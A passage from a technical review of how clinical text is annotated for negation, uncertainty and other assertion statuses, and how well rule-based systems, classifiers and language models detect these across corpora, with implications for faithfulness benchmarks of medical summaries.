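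This kind of labelling takes a lot of work. In *Temporal Annotation of German Clinical Language in Real and Synthetic Clinical Documents*, the training portion alone has 15,567 events and 33,543 relations.

### How the annotators worked

Annotation projects usually begin with written guidelines. Two people then label the same text separately, and a third, the adjudicator, settles their disagreements. BioScope's two annotators were linguistics students who could consult the chief linguist but were not allowed to discuss the labelling with each other. The chief linguist revised the guidelines several times as new problems came up.

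Good guidelines include instructions for borderline cases. Mahajan and colleagues provided the label "undetermined" for notes such as "Plan: Lasix", which could refer to a new drug or one the patient already takes. Annotators gave this label to 557 of the 7,230 mentions in the training notes, which suggests forcing a choice would have produced many arbitrary labels.

They also instructed annotators to label what they thought was really happening, even if that depended on medical knowledge not in the text. For example, someone who knows that a Z-Pak is a five-day course of antibiotics would probably label "Plan: Z-Pak" as the start of a drug. This instruction makes sense for reconstructing a patient's medication history, but it would be wrong for a faithfulness test because it would allow a summary to state as fact something that the note only implies to an expert.

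Adjudication does not correct mistakes that both annotators make. To find out how common these were in BioScope, the chief linguist checked examples on which the students had agreed exactly, 200 chosen at random from each type of text. She agreed with about 96% of the negation scopes and 99% of the speculation scopes, so shared mistakes were rare.

The organisers of the 2010 challenge went further because agreement was poor on some labels. They employed 12 part-time annotators, eight of them with clinical training. Two people labelled each document, then a reviewer settled their disagreements and could also change labels they agreed on. Annotators then went through the notes again to check specific points, such as whether the status was correct, and a final software check looked for departures from the guidelines. The work took 1,378 hours, or more than an hour and a half per document, though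 this included marking the problems, tests and treatments and the relations between them.

The extra rounds mattered most for the rare labels. The F1 score of the first-round labels against the final ones was 0.92 for "absent" but 0.65 for "possible" and 0.55 for "conditional". After the reviewer's round, the scores for "possible" and "conditional" rose only to 0.78 and 0.70. These scores measure how much the labels changed, and the final labels could still be wrong. Of the mentions that ended up as "possible", "hypothetical" or "conditional", the annotators had first labelled between 31% and 38% as "present". People reading quickly made the same mistake that appears in the summary of Mrs A's visit.

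Interviews with the annotators suggest that the inconsistency arose partly because the rules kept changing. Several complained about this, and one had almost stopped looking at the guidelines by the end because so much in them was out of date.

### Machine-assisted review

In the 2007 test of ConText, Chapman and colleagues had the physician check his labels against the software's. He added the 82 conditions he had missed and changed 35 temporality labels but only four negation labels. Finding every mention was thus his main difficulty, and temporality was much harder to judge than negation.

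In 29 of the 35 temporality changes, the physician moved a condition from "historical" or "hypothetical" to "recent", which is ConText's default, so he may sometimes have been deferring to the software. The paper cites an earlier study in which Meystre and Haug found that a system had higher recall and the same precision when they scored it against labels reviewed this way. The review may have recovered conditions the annotators had missed, or it may have favoured the system. This kind of review also leaves in place any mistake that the physician and the software both made.

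Recent projects often start from software output. In *From annotation to adaptation* (2026), software marked the conditions in 490 French documents, and two annotators added times and relations but were not asked to correct the conditions. Any condition the software missed would stay unmarked, and the agreement figures for times and relations would not reflect the omission. For *Granular by design* (2026), clinical staff corrected software labels for medicines, and a pharmacist checked the corrections. Nobody labelled the text independently, so the researchers could not calculate agreement, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

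### Agreement by category

Annotators agree more easily on whether a text mentions something relevant than on what the text says about it. In *Developing a manually annotated clinical document corpus to identify phenotypic information*, a pilot study on inflammatory bowel disease, agreement was 0.87 on whether a document was relevant and 0.72 on the individual concepts. The clinicians found the context of each concept even harder to label.

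For changes to medicines, Mahajan and colleagues report these kappas:

| Decision | Kappa |
|---|---|
| whether the note discusses a change | 0.88 |
| type of change | 0.87 |
| temporality | 0.94 |
| certainty | 0.75 |
| actor | 0.72 |

Sentences such as "We might suggest that she be started on Cisapride" lowered agreement on certainty. Notes such as "Stopped Detrol", which omit who stopped the drug, lowered agreement on the actor.

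The high kappa for temporality is surprising, since annotators of the Dutch corpus behind *ContextD* agreed much less often on historical conditions. One likely reason is that a patient starts or stops a drug at a particular time, whereas an illness can be both old and current. The kappa also covers only the 367 events that both annotators had identified as changes, so the most confusing cases were probably excluded. FBK, the Italian research institute behind the E3C corpus, likewise calculated agreement on attributes only for items that both annotators had found, in a sample of six documents.

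Vincze and colleagues measured agreement on cues and scopes as an F1 score, treating one student's labels as correct and scoring the other's against them.

| Text | Negation cue | Negation scope | Speculation cue | Speculation scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| radiology reports | 90.7 | 76.3 | 84.0 | 81.9 |
| abstracts | 91.5 | 92.5 | 79.1 | 76.7 |
| full papers | 79.4 | 70.9 | 77.6 | 62.5 |

The students found negation cues more consistently than speculation cues in all three kinds of text. The scope figures count a match only when both ends of the scope are identical, so they may understate agreement for practical purposes. In *SemClinBr*, which covers 1,000 Portuguese documents, agreement on medical concepts rose with a looser matching rule, from 0.71 when annotators had to mark the same words and choose the same detailed category to 0.92 when overlapping words and the same broad category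 were enough.

Overall agreement can also hide trouble with rare labels. Suppose that two annotators label 1,000 mentions, each marks 50 of them (5%) as something other than present, and they agree on 92% of the mentions overall. By chance alone they would agree on

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

so that

Kappa = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16

Kappa is so low because the annotators rarely agreed on which mentions were non-present, even though they agreed on 92% of mentions overall. Between them they marked 90 mentions as non-present, but both marked only ten of these. Each annotator marked 40 that the other did not. A faithfulness test needs the mentions flagged as non-present.

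The 2010 organisers calculated agreement separately for each label, as 2 × matches / (2 × matches + non-matches). By that measure, the two annotators in the example would score 0.95 or more for "present" and 0.20 for everything else.

### The scores beneath the 2010 average

The best entry in the 2010 competition, by de Bruijn and colleagues, had a micro-averaged F1 of 0.936. MITRE's entry scored 0.934, and the entry by Kim and colleagues came sixth of 21 with 0.930. The table compares their scores for each label with the first-round agreement between annotators on problems that both annotators found. The macro averages for the first two systems and for the annotators are calculated from the label scores.

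| Label | Test mentions | Annotators | de Bruijn | MITRE | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | 13,025 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| absent | 3,609 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| possible | 883 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| hypothetical | 717 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| conditional | 171 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| someone else's | 145 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| micro average | 18,550 | 0.91 | 0.936 | 0.934 | 0.930 |
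| macro average | | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The winner has the lowest macro average of the three systems. Their micro averages are within 0.006 of each other, so the official ranking depended on small differences in the common labels.

Rarity does not fully explain the low scores. Other people's conditions were the rarest category, but all three systems scored above 0.8 on them, probably because many appear under a family history heading. The systems did worst on "possible" and "conditional", the two labels annotators agreed on least. Inconsistent training labels were part of the problem. The guidelines classed allergies as conditional, but MITRE's researchers found that annotators had labelled "allergic to Penicillin" as present and "allergic to sulfa" as conditional.

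The difficulty with "possible" matters most for faithfulness, because a test for overstated certainty depends on that label. Of the 883 problems annotated as "possible", MITRE's program labelled 383 (43%) as present. Across all categories, 70% of its errors were mentions wrongly labelled as present, and these errors barely affect the average score because 70% of all mentions really are present.

After the competition, Kim and colleagues tried to recognise the rare labels better. They trained a separate classifier for each label and added clues such as section headings about allergies and question marks next to the condition, which often signal doubt. The F1 score rose from 0.58 to 0.64 for "possible" and from 0.36 to 0.44 for "conditional", and the micro-averaged F1 reached 0.942, above the winning score. The improved program still missed about 70% of the conditional problems.

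## Cross-corpus experiments: why high scores did not carry over

In the 2010 competition, the training and test notes came from the same collection, and the same team of annotators labeled them. The three programs compared above all reached an F1 of 0.94 on absent conditions, which made negation look solved. *Negation's Not Solved* (Wu, Miller and colleagues, 2014) tested whether scores like these hold on a different corpus.

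### The 2014 experiment

The researchers took four collections in which annotators had marked medical terms and recorded whether each one was negated.

| Corpus | Text | Terms marked | Negated terms in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHARP | radiology reports on narrowed arteries; breast cancer progress notes | diseases, symptoms, drugs, procedures, laboratory tests, body parts | 48 of 1,154 (4.2%) |
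| i2b2 | the 2010 competition notes | medical problems | 3,609 of 18,550 (19.5%) |
| MiPACQ | online medical encyclopedia articles; doctors' questions; notes on colon cancer | 17 broad groups | 158 of 1,721 (9.2%) |
| NegEx test set | selected sentences from 120 Pittsburgh reports of six types | symptoms, diseases and findings | 491 of 2,371 (20.7%) |

The study compared a version of NegEx, with its rules unchanged, to a classifier trained on labelled examples. The classifier used the words around each term, the nearest cue from an expert's list, and the grammatical links between the term and a negating word. Both programs received the correct terms from the human annotation, so every error was about negation.

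The table gives the F1 scores for negated terms, in percent. Each column is a test set.

| Program | SHARP | i2b2 | MiPACQ | NegEx test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx rules | 62.3 | 82.1 | 71.3 | 95.3 |
| classifier trained on SHARP | 93.5 | 80.7 | 61.2 | 87.3 |
| classifier trained on i2b2 | 74.7 | 93.6 | 71.9 | 95.4 |
| classifier trained on MiPACQ | 72.9 | 82.6 | 73.6 | 59.3 |
| classifier trained on the NegEx test set | 58.6 | 81.1 | 70.6 | – |
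| classifier trained on the other three corpora | 79.0 | 83.9 | 69.1 | 69.9 |

The rules scored 95.3% on sentences from the medical centre where their developers had worked, but 62.3% on SHARP. The classifier trained on i2b2 scored 93.6% on i2b2 and 74.7% on SHARP, but 95.4% on the NegEx test set. A classifier trained on the NegEx sentences scored only 81.1% on i2b2, so good transfer in one direction did not guarantee it in the other. Every program had difficulty with MiPACQ, including the classifier trained on it, perhaps because MiPACQ mixes clinical notes with text that doctors did not write about a patient.

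F1 fell on SHARP partly because negated terms are rarer there, which gives false alarms more weight. A detector that finds 95% of negated terms and wrongly negates 1% of the rest would have an F1 of about 96% with the proportions in the NegEx test set and 87% with those in SHARP. That leaves most of the drop from 95.3% to 62.3% unexplained, and the classifier trained on SHARP's own notes did score high there. However, SHARP's test set has only 48 negated terms, so a handful of errors moves the score by several points.

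### Explanations that fell short

All four annotation projects had reported high agreement among their own annotators, but Wu and colleagues found that the projects' guidelines differed. The i2b2 annotators recorded what the doctor meant, so they labelled "afebrile" as an absent problem. The other three projects looked for a separate negating word, which "afebrile" lacks, so they did not mark it as negated. A classifier that has learned the i2b2 rule will therefore lose marks on the other three corpora for correctly reading the patient's condition.

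This mismatch was too small to explain the results. In a set of 3,609 negated i2b2 terms, 299 (8.3%) were single words or abbreviations with a built-in negation, including 124 cases of "afebrile". These may help explain why one-word terms were easy in i2b2 and much harder in the other corpora. The researchers could not measure the full effect of the guidelines because no text was labeled under two sets of them.

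The guidelines also differed in how much text counted as one term. The NegEx test set treats the whole statement "Right ventricular function is normal" as a single term, whereas SHARP's annotators mostly marked short dictionary terms. Longer terms were harder to classify in every corpus. However, training on the long phrases in the NegEx test set gave results similar to training on the shorter ones in SHARP or MiPACQ, which suggests that this difference did not cause the drop in scores between corpora.

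The type of term did not account for the gap either. SHARP and MiPACQ both cover drugs, procedures and body parts, but classifiers trained on them did not perform alike on those types. The classifier trained on SHARP did relatively badly on several types that were in its training data, and classifiers trained only on medical problems were not consistently worse on types missing from theirs.

To test how the amount of training data affected scores, the researchers trained the classifier on 10% of the i2b2 training data, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, averaging five random samples at each size. On i2b2's own test notes, the score was still rising when the classifier had all the data. On SHARP and MiPACQ, the score levelled off once the classifier had about 20% of the data, so most of the remaining examples improved performance only on i2b2. Mixing corpora gave no consistent benefit. Adding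 i2b2 data to SHARP's own training data lowered the SHARP score from 93.5% to 90.9%, while adding MiPACQ data raised it to 94.6%, possibly because both contain notes from the Mayo Clinic. On the NegEx test set, training on the other three corpora together gave 69.9%, far below the 95.4% from i2b2 alone.

Finally, they ranked the clues that best predicted negation in each corpus. The word "no" close to the term ranked at or near the top in every corpus. "Denies" within the ten preceding words ranked 13th over all four corpora but 1,195th in SHARP, since radiologists describe images and seldom report what patients say. That may explain some of the trouble with SHARP, but not why MiPACQ was harder, because its top clues were much the same as those in the other corpora.

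These tests covered one factor at a time, but hospital, note type, choice of terms and guidelines all changed together from one corpus to the next. Several small effects could add up to a large one, and the design could not separate them.

Wu and colleagues concluded that negation detection is easy to optimise but hard to generalise. They found it easy to tune a program to score well on a corpus when they had labelled examples from it, but hard to make one that also worked on text for which nobody had tuned it. Most of the high scores in earlier papers showed only that a method could be optimised, because each team had developed and tested its program on similar text. Wu and colleagues advised hospitals to label some local notes for training or to adapt the rules by hand. They also tried a method that lets a classifier learn general and corpus-specific patterns side by side, but it too needs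 labelled examples from the target corpus, and it scored significantly higher than plain pooling only on i2b2.

### Transfer between institutions with language models

A language model is trained on far more varied text than any of these classifiers, so it might perform better on notes from a new hospital. *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) tested this and removed one difficulty of the 2014 study by having a single team label 1,588 notes from four sources under one set of guidelines. The team marked problems, tests, drugs and other treatments, along with 16 kinds of modifier, including negation, certainty and the person who has the condition.

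The researchers trained the models on 1,413 notes, 1,292 from UT Physicians, a medical group in Texas, and the rest from sample transcripts and intensive-care notes. They held out 50 i2b2 notes as the unfamiliar source. They compared LLaMA, a family of open language models from Meta, with BERT, an older and much smaller model that labels text but does not write it. The table gives F1 scores, where an answer is counted as correct only if it marked exactly the right words.

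| Task | Model | UT Physicians | i2b2 (unseen) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finding terms | LLaMA-3-70B | 0.932 | 0.872 | 0.060 |
| | BERT | 0.921 | 0.798 | 0.123 |
| finding modifiers | LLaMA-3-70B | 0.937 | 0.744 | 0.193 |
| | BERT | 0.898 | 0.703 | 0.195 |

LLaMA scored higher than BERT in every comparison, and its score for finding terms fell only half as much as BERT's when the corpus changed. On modifiers, which carry the assertion status, the two models' scores fell by the same amount. Some of that drop came only from errors in where a phrase begins and ends. When the researchers also accepted answers that overlapped the right words, LLaMA's modifier score fell from 0.953 to 0.828, a drop about a third smaller than under exact matching.

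These scores pool negation with modifiers such as dosage and body location, so they don't show how well negation alone carried over. By the paper's counts, negation made up about 23% of the modifiers in the UT Physicians test notes and 8% of those in the i2b2 notes. The i2b2 sample had almost no modifiers for other statuses, with 12 for certainty, one for a condition that applies only in certain situations, and none for an experiencer other than the patient. The study therefore provides good evidence that modifiers transfer less well than terms, but very little evidence about certainty or experiencer.

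Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, also kept the annotators constant. They trained 11 open language models on notes from one Colombian psychiatric hospital and tested them on notes from another, labelled by the same clinicians. Across 97 psychiatric concepts, such as delusions and depressed mood, macro-averaged F1 fell by between 0.02 and 0.16, and larger models generally lost less. The small model Qwen2.5-7B lost the most, dropping from 0.81 to 0.65, mostly because it missed more mentions. The models only had to report that a note mentioned a concept, not whether the patient currently had the symptom, had denied it or used to have it. The researchers say that these distinctions need separate validation and that the raw output should not be read as a list of current symptoms.

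*Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* reports a similar result for a model trained on notes from a sleep clinic in Bern, Switzerland. The model's macro-averaged F1 was 0.92 on the clinic's notes and, without further training, 0.88 on 250 American discharge summaries.

Losses were larger between notes from the United States and Pakistan. Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, trained four medical language models on i2b2 notes to find problems, tests and treatments. The models scored between 0.84 and 0.87 on i2b2 and between 0.58 and 0.71 on notes from a Pakistani cancer hospital. Training on the Pakistani notes raised the scores there to between 0.78 and 0.83, but those models scored only 0.42 to 0.62 on i2b2. The researchers attribute the losses to biases in the training data.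 However, different teams labelled the two sets, so some of the loss could come from the kind of guideline mismatch that Wu and colleagues found.

GPT-3.5, which had no training on either set, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.77 on i2b2 and 0.91 on the Pakistani notes. This is weak evidence that it avoids the drop between datasets, because the researchers seem to have calculated its scores differently. Its accuracy and recall are identical to four decimal places in every test, while the other models' differ widely.

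Across these studies, scores tended to drop less when one team had labelled the notes from both places. This is only a hint that differences in labelling guidelines still matter, because the studies also differ in task and language. Most of the models date from 2023 to early 2025. A larger current model's scores would probably drop less, but that needs testing on assertion status in particular.

### Newer models and local tuning

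Newer models score very high on negation within one hospital system. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave three of these models written rules and ten labelled reports as examples. GPT-5.3 Chat reached an F1 of 0.974, Gemma 4 reached 0.957 and Qwen3.6-Plus reached 0.950. All 6,000 reports came from three branches of one system, and the researchers split them at random between training and testing. They had no outside test set, and they expect differences in reporting style to lower performance elsewhere.

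Their labels also suit a particular purpose, preventing false alerts when a report mentions a dangerous condition. "Infarct (dead tissue from a blocked blood supply) cannot be excluded" is grouped with the positive findings. A statement that a scan could not show whether there was an infarct, for instance because the patient moved, is grouped with the negated ones. That is reasonable for alerts, but a faithfulness test that used these labels would accept "no infarct" as a summary of a blurred scan.

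Weng and colleagues point out that a hospital can write its own labelling policy into the prompt without retraining the model. This makes local tuning much less work. They estimate six to twelve hours for writing their prompt, against 63 to 126 hours for labelling 4,200 reports by hand. Tuning the prompt is still optimisation in the sense of the 2014 paper, because they revised it repeatedly on about 80 reports from the same collection.

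In the University of Washington thesis *Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models (LLMs) in the Clinical Domain*, Fu (2025) sought a more general solution by training one model on many public medical datasets. Fu then tested it, without examples in the prompt, on 15 datasets not used in training, and it did better than some larger models. This is evidence of transfer to new datasets and tasks, which may be easier or harder than transfer between hospitals.

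Fu also examined data contamination, the overlap between a model's training text and its test text. Fu reviewed 50 studies, ran experiments on four open models, and found that three common assumptions behind methods for detecting contamination did not hold when the kind of text changed. The training text was undisclosed for all ten leading models on one public leaderboard. Keeping i2b2 notes out of the last stage of training, as Hu and colleagues did, therefore cannot guarantee that a model was not trained on them earlier.

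### What this means for a faithfulness benchmark

Suppose a team builds a faithfulness benchmark entirely from radiology reports, and a judge model scores 95% on it. The benchmark will contain many cases of "no evidence of" and few of "denies", "mother had" or "return if". The score is therefore weak evidence of how the judge will perform on summaries of consultations, where those cues are common. Adding radiology reports would not help much, just as adding i2b2 data stopped improving performance on other corpora.

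A better design would include several types of text and keep at least one entirely out of development. Splitting documents at random is not enough, since the test documents then resemble those used to adjust the prompt. The team should also publish a score for each type of text. When Wu and colleagues trained on all four corpora, the macro-averaged F1 over three test sets was 85.8%. The micro average was higher, at 91.9%, because i2b2 supplied most of the terms, and it obscures the score of 75.3% on MiPACQ.

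Combining existing corpora could provide this variety, but their labels may conflict. For example, a summary that says "no fever" is faithful to a source note that says "afebrile". A tester relying on SHARP's labels would find no negated fever in the note and might count the summary as wrong. One team should therefore relabel a sample from every corpus under the same rules before anyone compares the scores.

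Rare but serious statements also need separate results for each type of text. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, one language model's recall for suicidal thoughts was 1.00 on one set of notes and 0.80 on another, although its overall performance carried over well. Researchers sometimes merge rare categories. *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports*, a study of blood clots in the lung, merged "probable negative" and "probable positive" into one class because its 173 reports had too few of either. A faithfulness test that used this merged class could not detect a summary that changed "probably no clot" to "probably a clot".

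## Tests of language models that label or retrieve qualified facts

The simplest way to test whether a language model can read assertion status is to show it a note, point to a condition and ask for the label. The 2010 i2b2 notes work well for this because every problem in them is already labeled and older programs' scores are available for comparison. But few people use a language model this way. They ask it questions about a patient, or they build a system that extracts facts from notes, stores them and retrieves them later. A label can be lost at any of those steps, even if the model would have given the right one when asked directly.

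### Labelling one condition at a time

*Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) tested ten systems on the 2010 notes. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest after further training (fine-tuning) on the 2010 training notes. Llama 3.1 8B had missed nearly all the hypothetical conditions when Agarwal and colleagues gave it only a few examples. Kocaman's team showed the fine-tuned model each condition with the two sentences before and after it, because it did worse with the whole document. They gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, written definitions and one example. All seven authors worked for John Snow Labs, which sells the software library that includes their own models.

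The table gives the F1 scores for three of the systems. The team also fine-tuned BioBERT, a much smaller model trained on biomedical text. The macro averages are calculated from the label scores.

| Label | Test mentions | Fine-tuned Llama | Fine-tuned BioBERT | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | 8,622 | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.937 |
| absent | 2,594 | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.891 |
| possible | 652 | 0.759 | 0.787 | 0.692 |
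| hypothetical | 445 | 0.911 | 0.918 | 0.677 |
| conditional | 148 | – | 0.590 | – |
| someone else's | 131 | 0.943 | 0.913 | 0.805 |
| weighted average | | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.901 |
| macro average, without conditional | | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.800 |

The paper describes 0.962 for Llama and 0.901 for GPT-4o as accuracy, but they are averages of the scores for each label, weighted by the number of mentions. The label "present" has 69% of the weight. If every label counts equally, the gap between the models grows from 0.06 to 0.11, mostly because GPT-4o did badly on hypothetical conditions and on conditions of people other than the patient.

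The researchers left "conditional" out of Llama's training because they found it hard to tell apart from "hypothetical". They write that the other models kept all six labels, but they give no conditional score for GPT-4o either. They scored Llama and GPT-4o on 12,444 of the 12,592 mentions, the number left after removing the 148 conditional ones. BioBERT was scored on those as well. Without the conditional label, BioBERT's average rises from 0.957 to 0.962, the same as Llama's, so Llama's apparent lead came from skipping the hardest label. Llama also took 294 seconds to label 100 mentions on a graphics processor, against 4 seconds for BioBERT.

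GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage in other ways. The fine-tuned models had been trained on thousands of examples of how the 2010 annotators worked. GPT-4o's prompt left out the annotators' rules for resolved problems and allergies and defined "absent" as explicitly negated, so GPT-4o could understand a note correctly and still be marked wrong. The i2b2 terms of use also forbid sending the notes to a cloud service, so the team replaced personal details and medical terms before giving the notes to GPT-4o, which may have made some sentences odd. The result is good evidence that training on a collection helps a model reproduce its labels, but weaker evidence about which model reads notes better.

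The example in GPT-4o's prompt labels "h/o bilateral DVTs" (a history of blood clots in both legs) as "present". The 2010 scheme has no label for past conditions, so this may well be correct under its rules. But a model that learned the rule would also label the pneumonia in Mrs A's note as present, which is one of the errors in her summary. A model could therefore score highly on these notes and still report old illnesses as current.

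The best scores on "possible" and "conditional" are 0.15 to 0.18 higher than those of the three 2010 systems compared earlier, though the comparison is rough because the competition's test set was larger. The best models still score about 0.2 lower on "possible" than on "present" and "absent". One reason may be that there are many ways to hedge. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), which grades doubt on a five-level scale, lists 30 distinct cues for "possible present" and nine for "certain absent".

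### Finding the conditions as well

In that test, someone had already found the conditions, but a model that summarises a note has to find them itself. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests 95 language models on 87 tasks, one of which requires this. The model reads a discharge summary or progress note from the 2010 collection, lists every medical problem, and assigns each problem one of the six labels. The test set has 253 documents.

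The main score is a micro-averaged F1 that counts a problem as correct only if the model both found it and labelled it correctly, so it combines errors in finding problems with errors in labelling them. Suppose a note contains 12 problems. Model A finds all 12 but gives four of them the wrong status, while Model B finds only six and labels them all correctly. If neither model reports a problem that isn't in the note, both score 0.67.

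| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8/12 = 0.67 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Model B | 6/6 = 1.00 | 6/12 = 0.50 | 0.67 |

The scores are the same, but Model A has made four false statements about the patient and Model B has made none. A faithfulness test would class Model A's errors as commissions and Model B's as omissions. The benchmark's second F1 measures only whether the model found the problem. Model A would score 1.00 on it and Model B 0.67, so a tester can compare the two F1 scores to tell which kind of error a model makes. Neither score shows which labels caused the errors.

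The prompt also defines the label "present" only with the words "Problems associated with the patient can be present", and it leaves out the annotators' order of precedence for problems that fit several labels. A model that labelled the denied "dyspnea on exertion" as absent would therefore get no credit, although it had interpreted the sentence correctly.

Examples in the prompt can teach such conventions, which may partly explain why they helped so much. Across all the tasks in *BRIDGE*, 91 of the 95 models scored higher with five examples than with none, while asking a model to reason step by step usually did not improve its score. Without examples, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average on the tasks that involve finding and labelling items in text, at 49.4 out of 100. That average includes tasks such as finding drug names, so it is only a rough guide to performance on assertion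 status. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Systems that store facts without their status

Many systems label each mention and then simplify the labels. *Extracting Post-Acute Sequelae of SARS-CoV-2 Infection Symptoms from Clinical Notes* (2025) describes a program for finding symptoms of long COVID. Its developers trained the labelling step partly on the 2010 notes, but reduced the labels to 1 for "present" and 0 for everything else. Two values are enough for counting patients who have a symptom. But a symptom the patient denied, one the doctor suspected and one the doctor only warned about all get a 0, so nobody could use the output to check a summary that says "she denies fatigue".

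Other systems keep no status at all. Stinard calculates how much accuracy this costs. Let *f* be the share of a condition's mentions that have any status other than "present". A system that treats every mention as present is wrong about exactly those mentions, so

Accuracy = 1 − *f*

To estimate *f*, Stinard built a knowledge graph from the hospital records of 43 patients in Boston. The graph is a database of links between patients and the facts in their notes. A program with 122 trigger patterns, in the style of NegEx and ConText, gave each link a status. Of the 3,943 links, it marked 442 as absent, 94 as possible, 71 as historical, eight as conditional and three as hypothetical, a total of 618.

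*f* = 618 / 3,943 = 0.157

Accuracy = 1 − 0.157 = 0.843

The figure of 84.3% depends heavily on what one counts and in which notes. The same calculation for other collections gives very different results:

| Collection | Share not present | Accuracy if all are treated as present |
|---|---|---|
| Stinard's graph, counting links | 15.7% | 84.3% |
| the same patients, counting mentions | 11.5% | 88.5% |
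| 2010 i2b2 test notes | 29.8% | 70.2% |
| ConText's emergency reports, negation only | 47.7% | 52.3% |

The labels behind the first two rows also contain errors. Stinard checked 189 mentions by hand and agreed with 89% of the program's labels, but with only half of its "possible" labels. Most of the mistakes were conditions near a word like "likely" that Stinard judged to be present. If half of the conditions in the 94 "possible" links are actually present, *f* falls to 14.5%. But none of the 618 links is marked as a relative's disease, although the notes have family history sections. Those diseases were either left out of the count or stored as the patient's own, and if they were stored as the patient's own, *f* is too low.

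Stinard presents 1 − *f* as the highest accuracy that any system without labels can achieve. This is true only if "present" is the most common status for every condition. If a record mentions pneumonia ten times and seven of those mentions rule it out, treating every mention as absent gives 70% accuracy, compared with 30% for treating every mention as present. The maximum accuracy for each condition is the share of its most common status, which is never lower than 1 − *f* and can be much higher. So 84.3% is the score of a system that consistently makes the same mistake as Mrs A's summary. A system with information about which conditions doctors usually rule out could score higher without storing any labels.

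Stinard also expresses the loss as entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of labels is, and argues that a system without labels loses information whenever any mention's correct label is something other than "present". This fails for a patient who denies chest pain at every visit. All the labels are "absent", so the entropy and the calculated loss are both zero, yet a system that treats the mentions as present gets every one wrong.

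The bound also depends on the system having discarded the original sentence. It therefore applies to databases of bare terms but not to systems that use retrieval-augmented generation, which pass whole passages to a language model. The model can read the word "no" in "no evidence of pneumonia" even when the passage has no stored label.

The calculation counts every error equally. In a separate safety score, Stinard gives double weight to an absent condition reported as present, because acting on a false diagnosis can be more dangerous than missing a true one. On the same links, the system that treats everything as present would score 0.73 by that measure instead of 0.84. The double weight is a default and does not come from data on harm.

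### What happened when the system kept the labels

Stinard then tested whether keeping the labels helps a language model answer questions about the patients. The test, ClinicalBench, has 400 questions in nine categories. Four categories concern negation, uncertainty, conditional statements and family history. The other five concern time, such as whether a condition is current or past, which event came first, and what changed between two hospital stays.

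The scheme has seven values. It keeps the six from 2010, but narrows "someone else's" to family history, and adds "historical". The shared names do not always mean the same thing in both schemes. Stinard's example of a conditional statement is "if febrile, start antibiotics", which the 2010 annotators would probably have called hypothetical.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered the questions with different kinds of help, and a program scored the answers by looking for keywords. The table gives the percentage marked correct.

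| What the model received | All 400 questions | Negation | Uncertainty | Past conditions | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no patient notes | 21.8 | 44.5 | 12.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| passages found by word matching | 52.0 | 71.8 | 35.0 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| graph without labels, plus passages | 50.0 | 66.4 | 37.5 | 42.0 | 55.0 |
| graph with labels, plus passages | 46.2 | 89.1 | 52.5 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
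| the same, routed by a guess at the question type | 60.2 | 75.5 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| the same, routed by the true question type | 68.5 | 81.8 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 62.5 |
| all the patient's notes | 59.2 | 85.5 | 35.0 | 62.0 | 82.5 |

With the labels added, overall accuracy fell from 50.0% to 46.2%, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.26). The labels corrected 80 wrong answers, 59 of them in the four categories about status, but made 95 right answers wrong, 73 of them in the categories about time.

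The wrong answers show that a label can mislead the model, which still has to work out whether the question is about what the label describes. Asked about the order of events, the model listed statuses instead. It read "history of depression" and concluded that the depression was over. For one family history question, it answered that the patient had lymphoma, although it was a relative who had the disease.

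Routing was Stinard's solution. The system first decides what type of question it has received and then searches the graph accordingly:

1. For a question about change, it compares the facts from one hospital stay with those from another.
2. For a question about the present, it keeps only facts marked as current.
3. For a question about the past, it keeps facts marked as past and adds any condition that appears in an earlier stay but not in the latest one, which it treats as resolved.
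4. For anything else, it does a general search.

The rule for past conditions treats an omission as a negation. A doctor who admits a patient with a broken wrist may not mention her asthma, and the system would then report that the asthma had resolved. The system might score well on this test, but a summary that did the same would be unfaithful.

Routing raised overall accuracy to 60.2%, or to 68.5% when the system was told each question's type. The gap arose because the system otherwise guessed the type with a keyword rule, which was right only 20% of the time on questions that needed a special search. At 60.2%, the routed graph was only one point better than the much simpler method of giving the model all the patient's notes. Its main advantage was on questions about current conditions, where the version told the question type scored 70% and the full notes scored 18%.

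### How far to trust the scores

The keyword scorer looked for words such as "no" or "absent" in answers to negation questions, without checking which condition they applied to. Stinard also tried a version with no language model. It answered more than 98% of the questions with "No relevant knowledge graph edges found" and scored 99.1% on negation, because that reply contains "No". The labelled graph gives the model phrases such as "Absent: pneumonia" to repeat, so part of the rise from 66% to 89% on negation may come from how answers were scored.

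Two outside physicians rated answers to 50 questions without knowing which system wrote them. An answer counted as correct only if both physicians called it fully correct. The model with no notes got 12 right (24%) and the model with the routed graph got 23 right (46%), a gain of 22 points (95% confidence interval 5 to 32).

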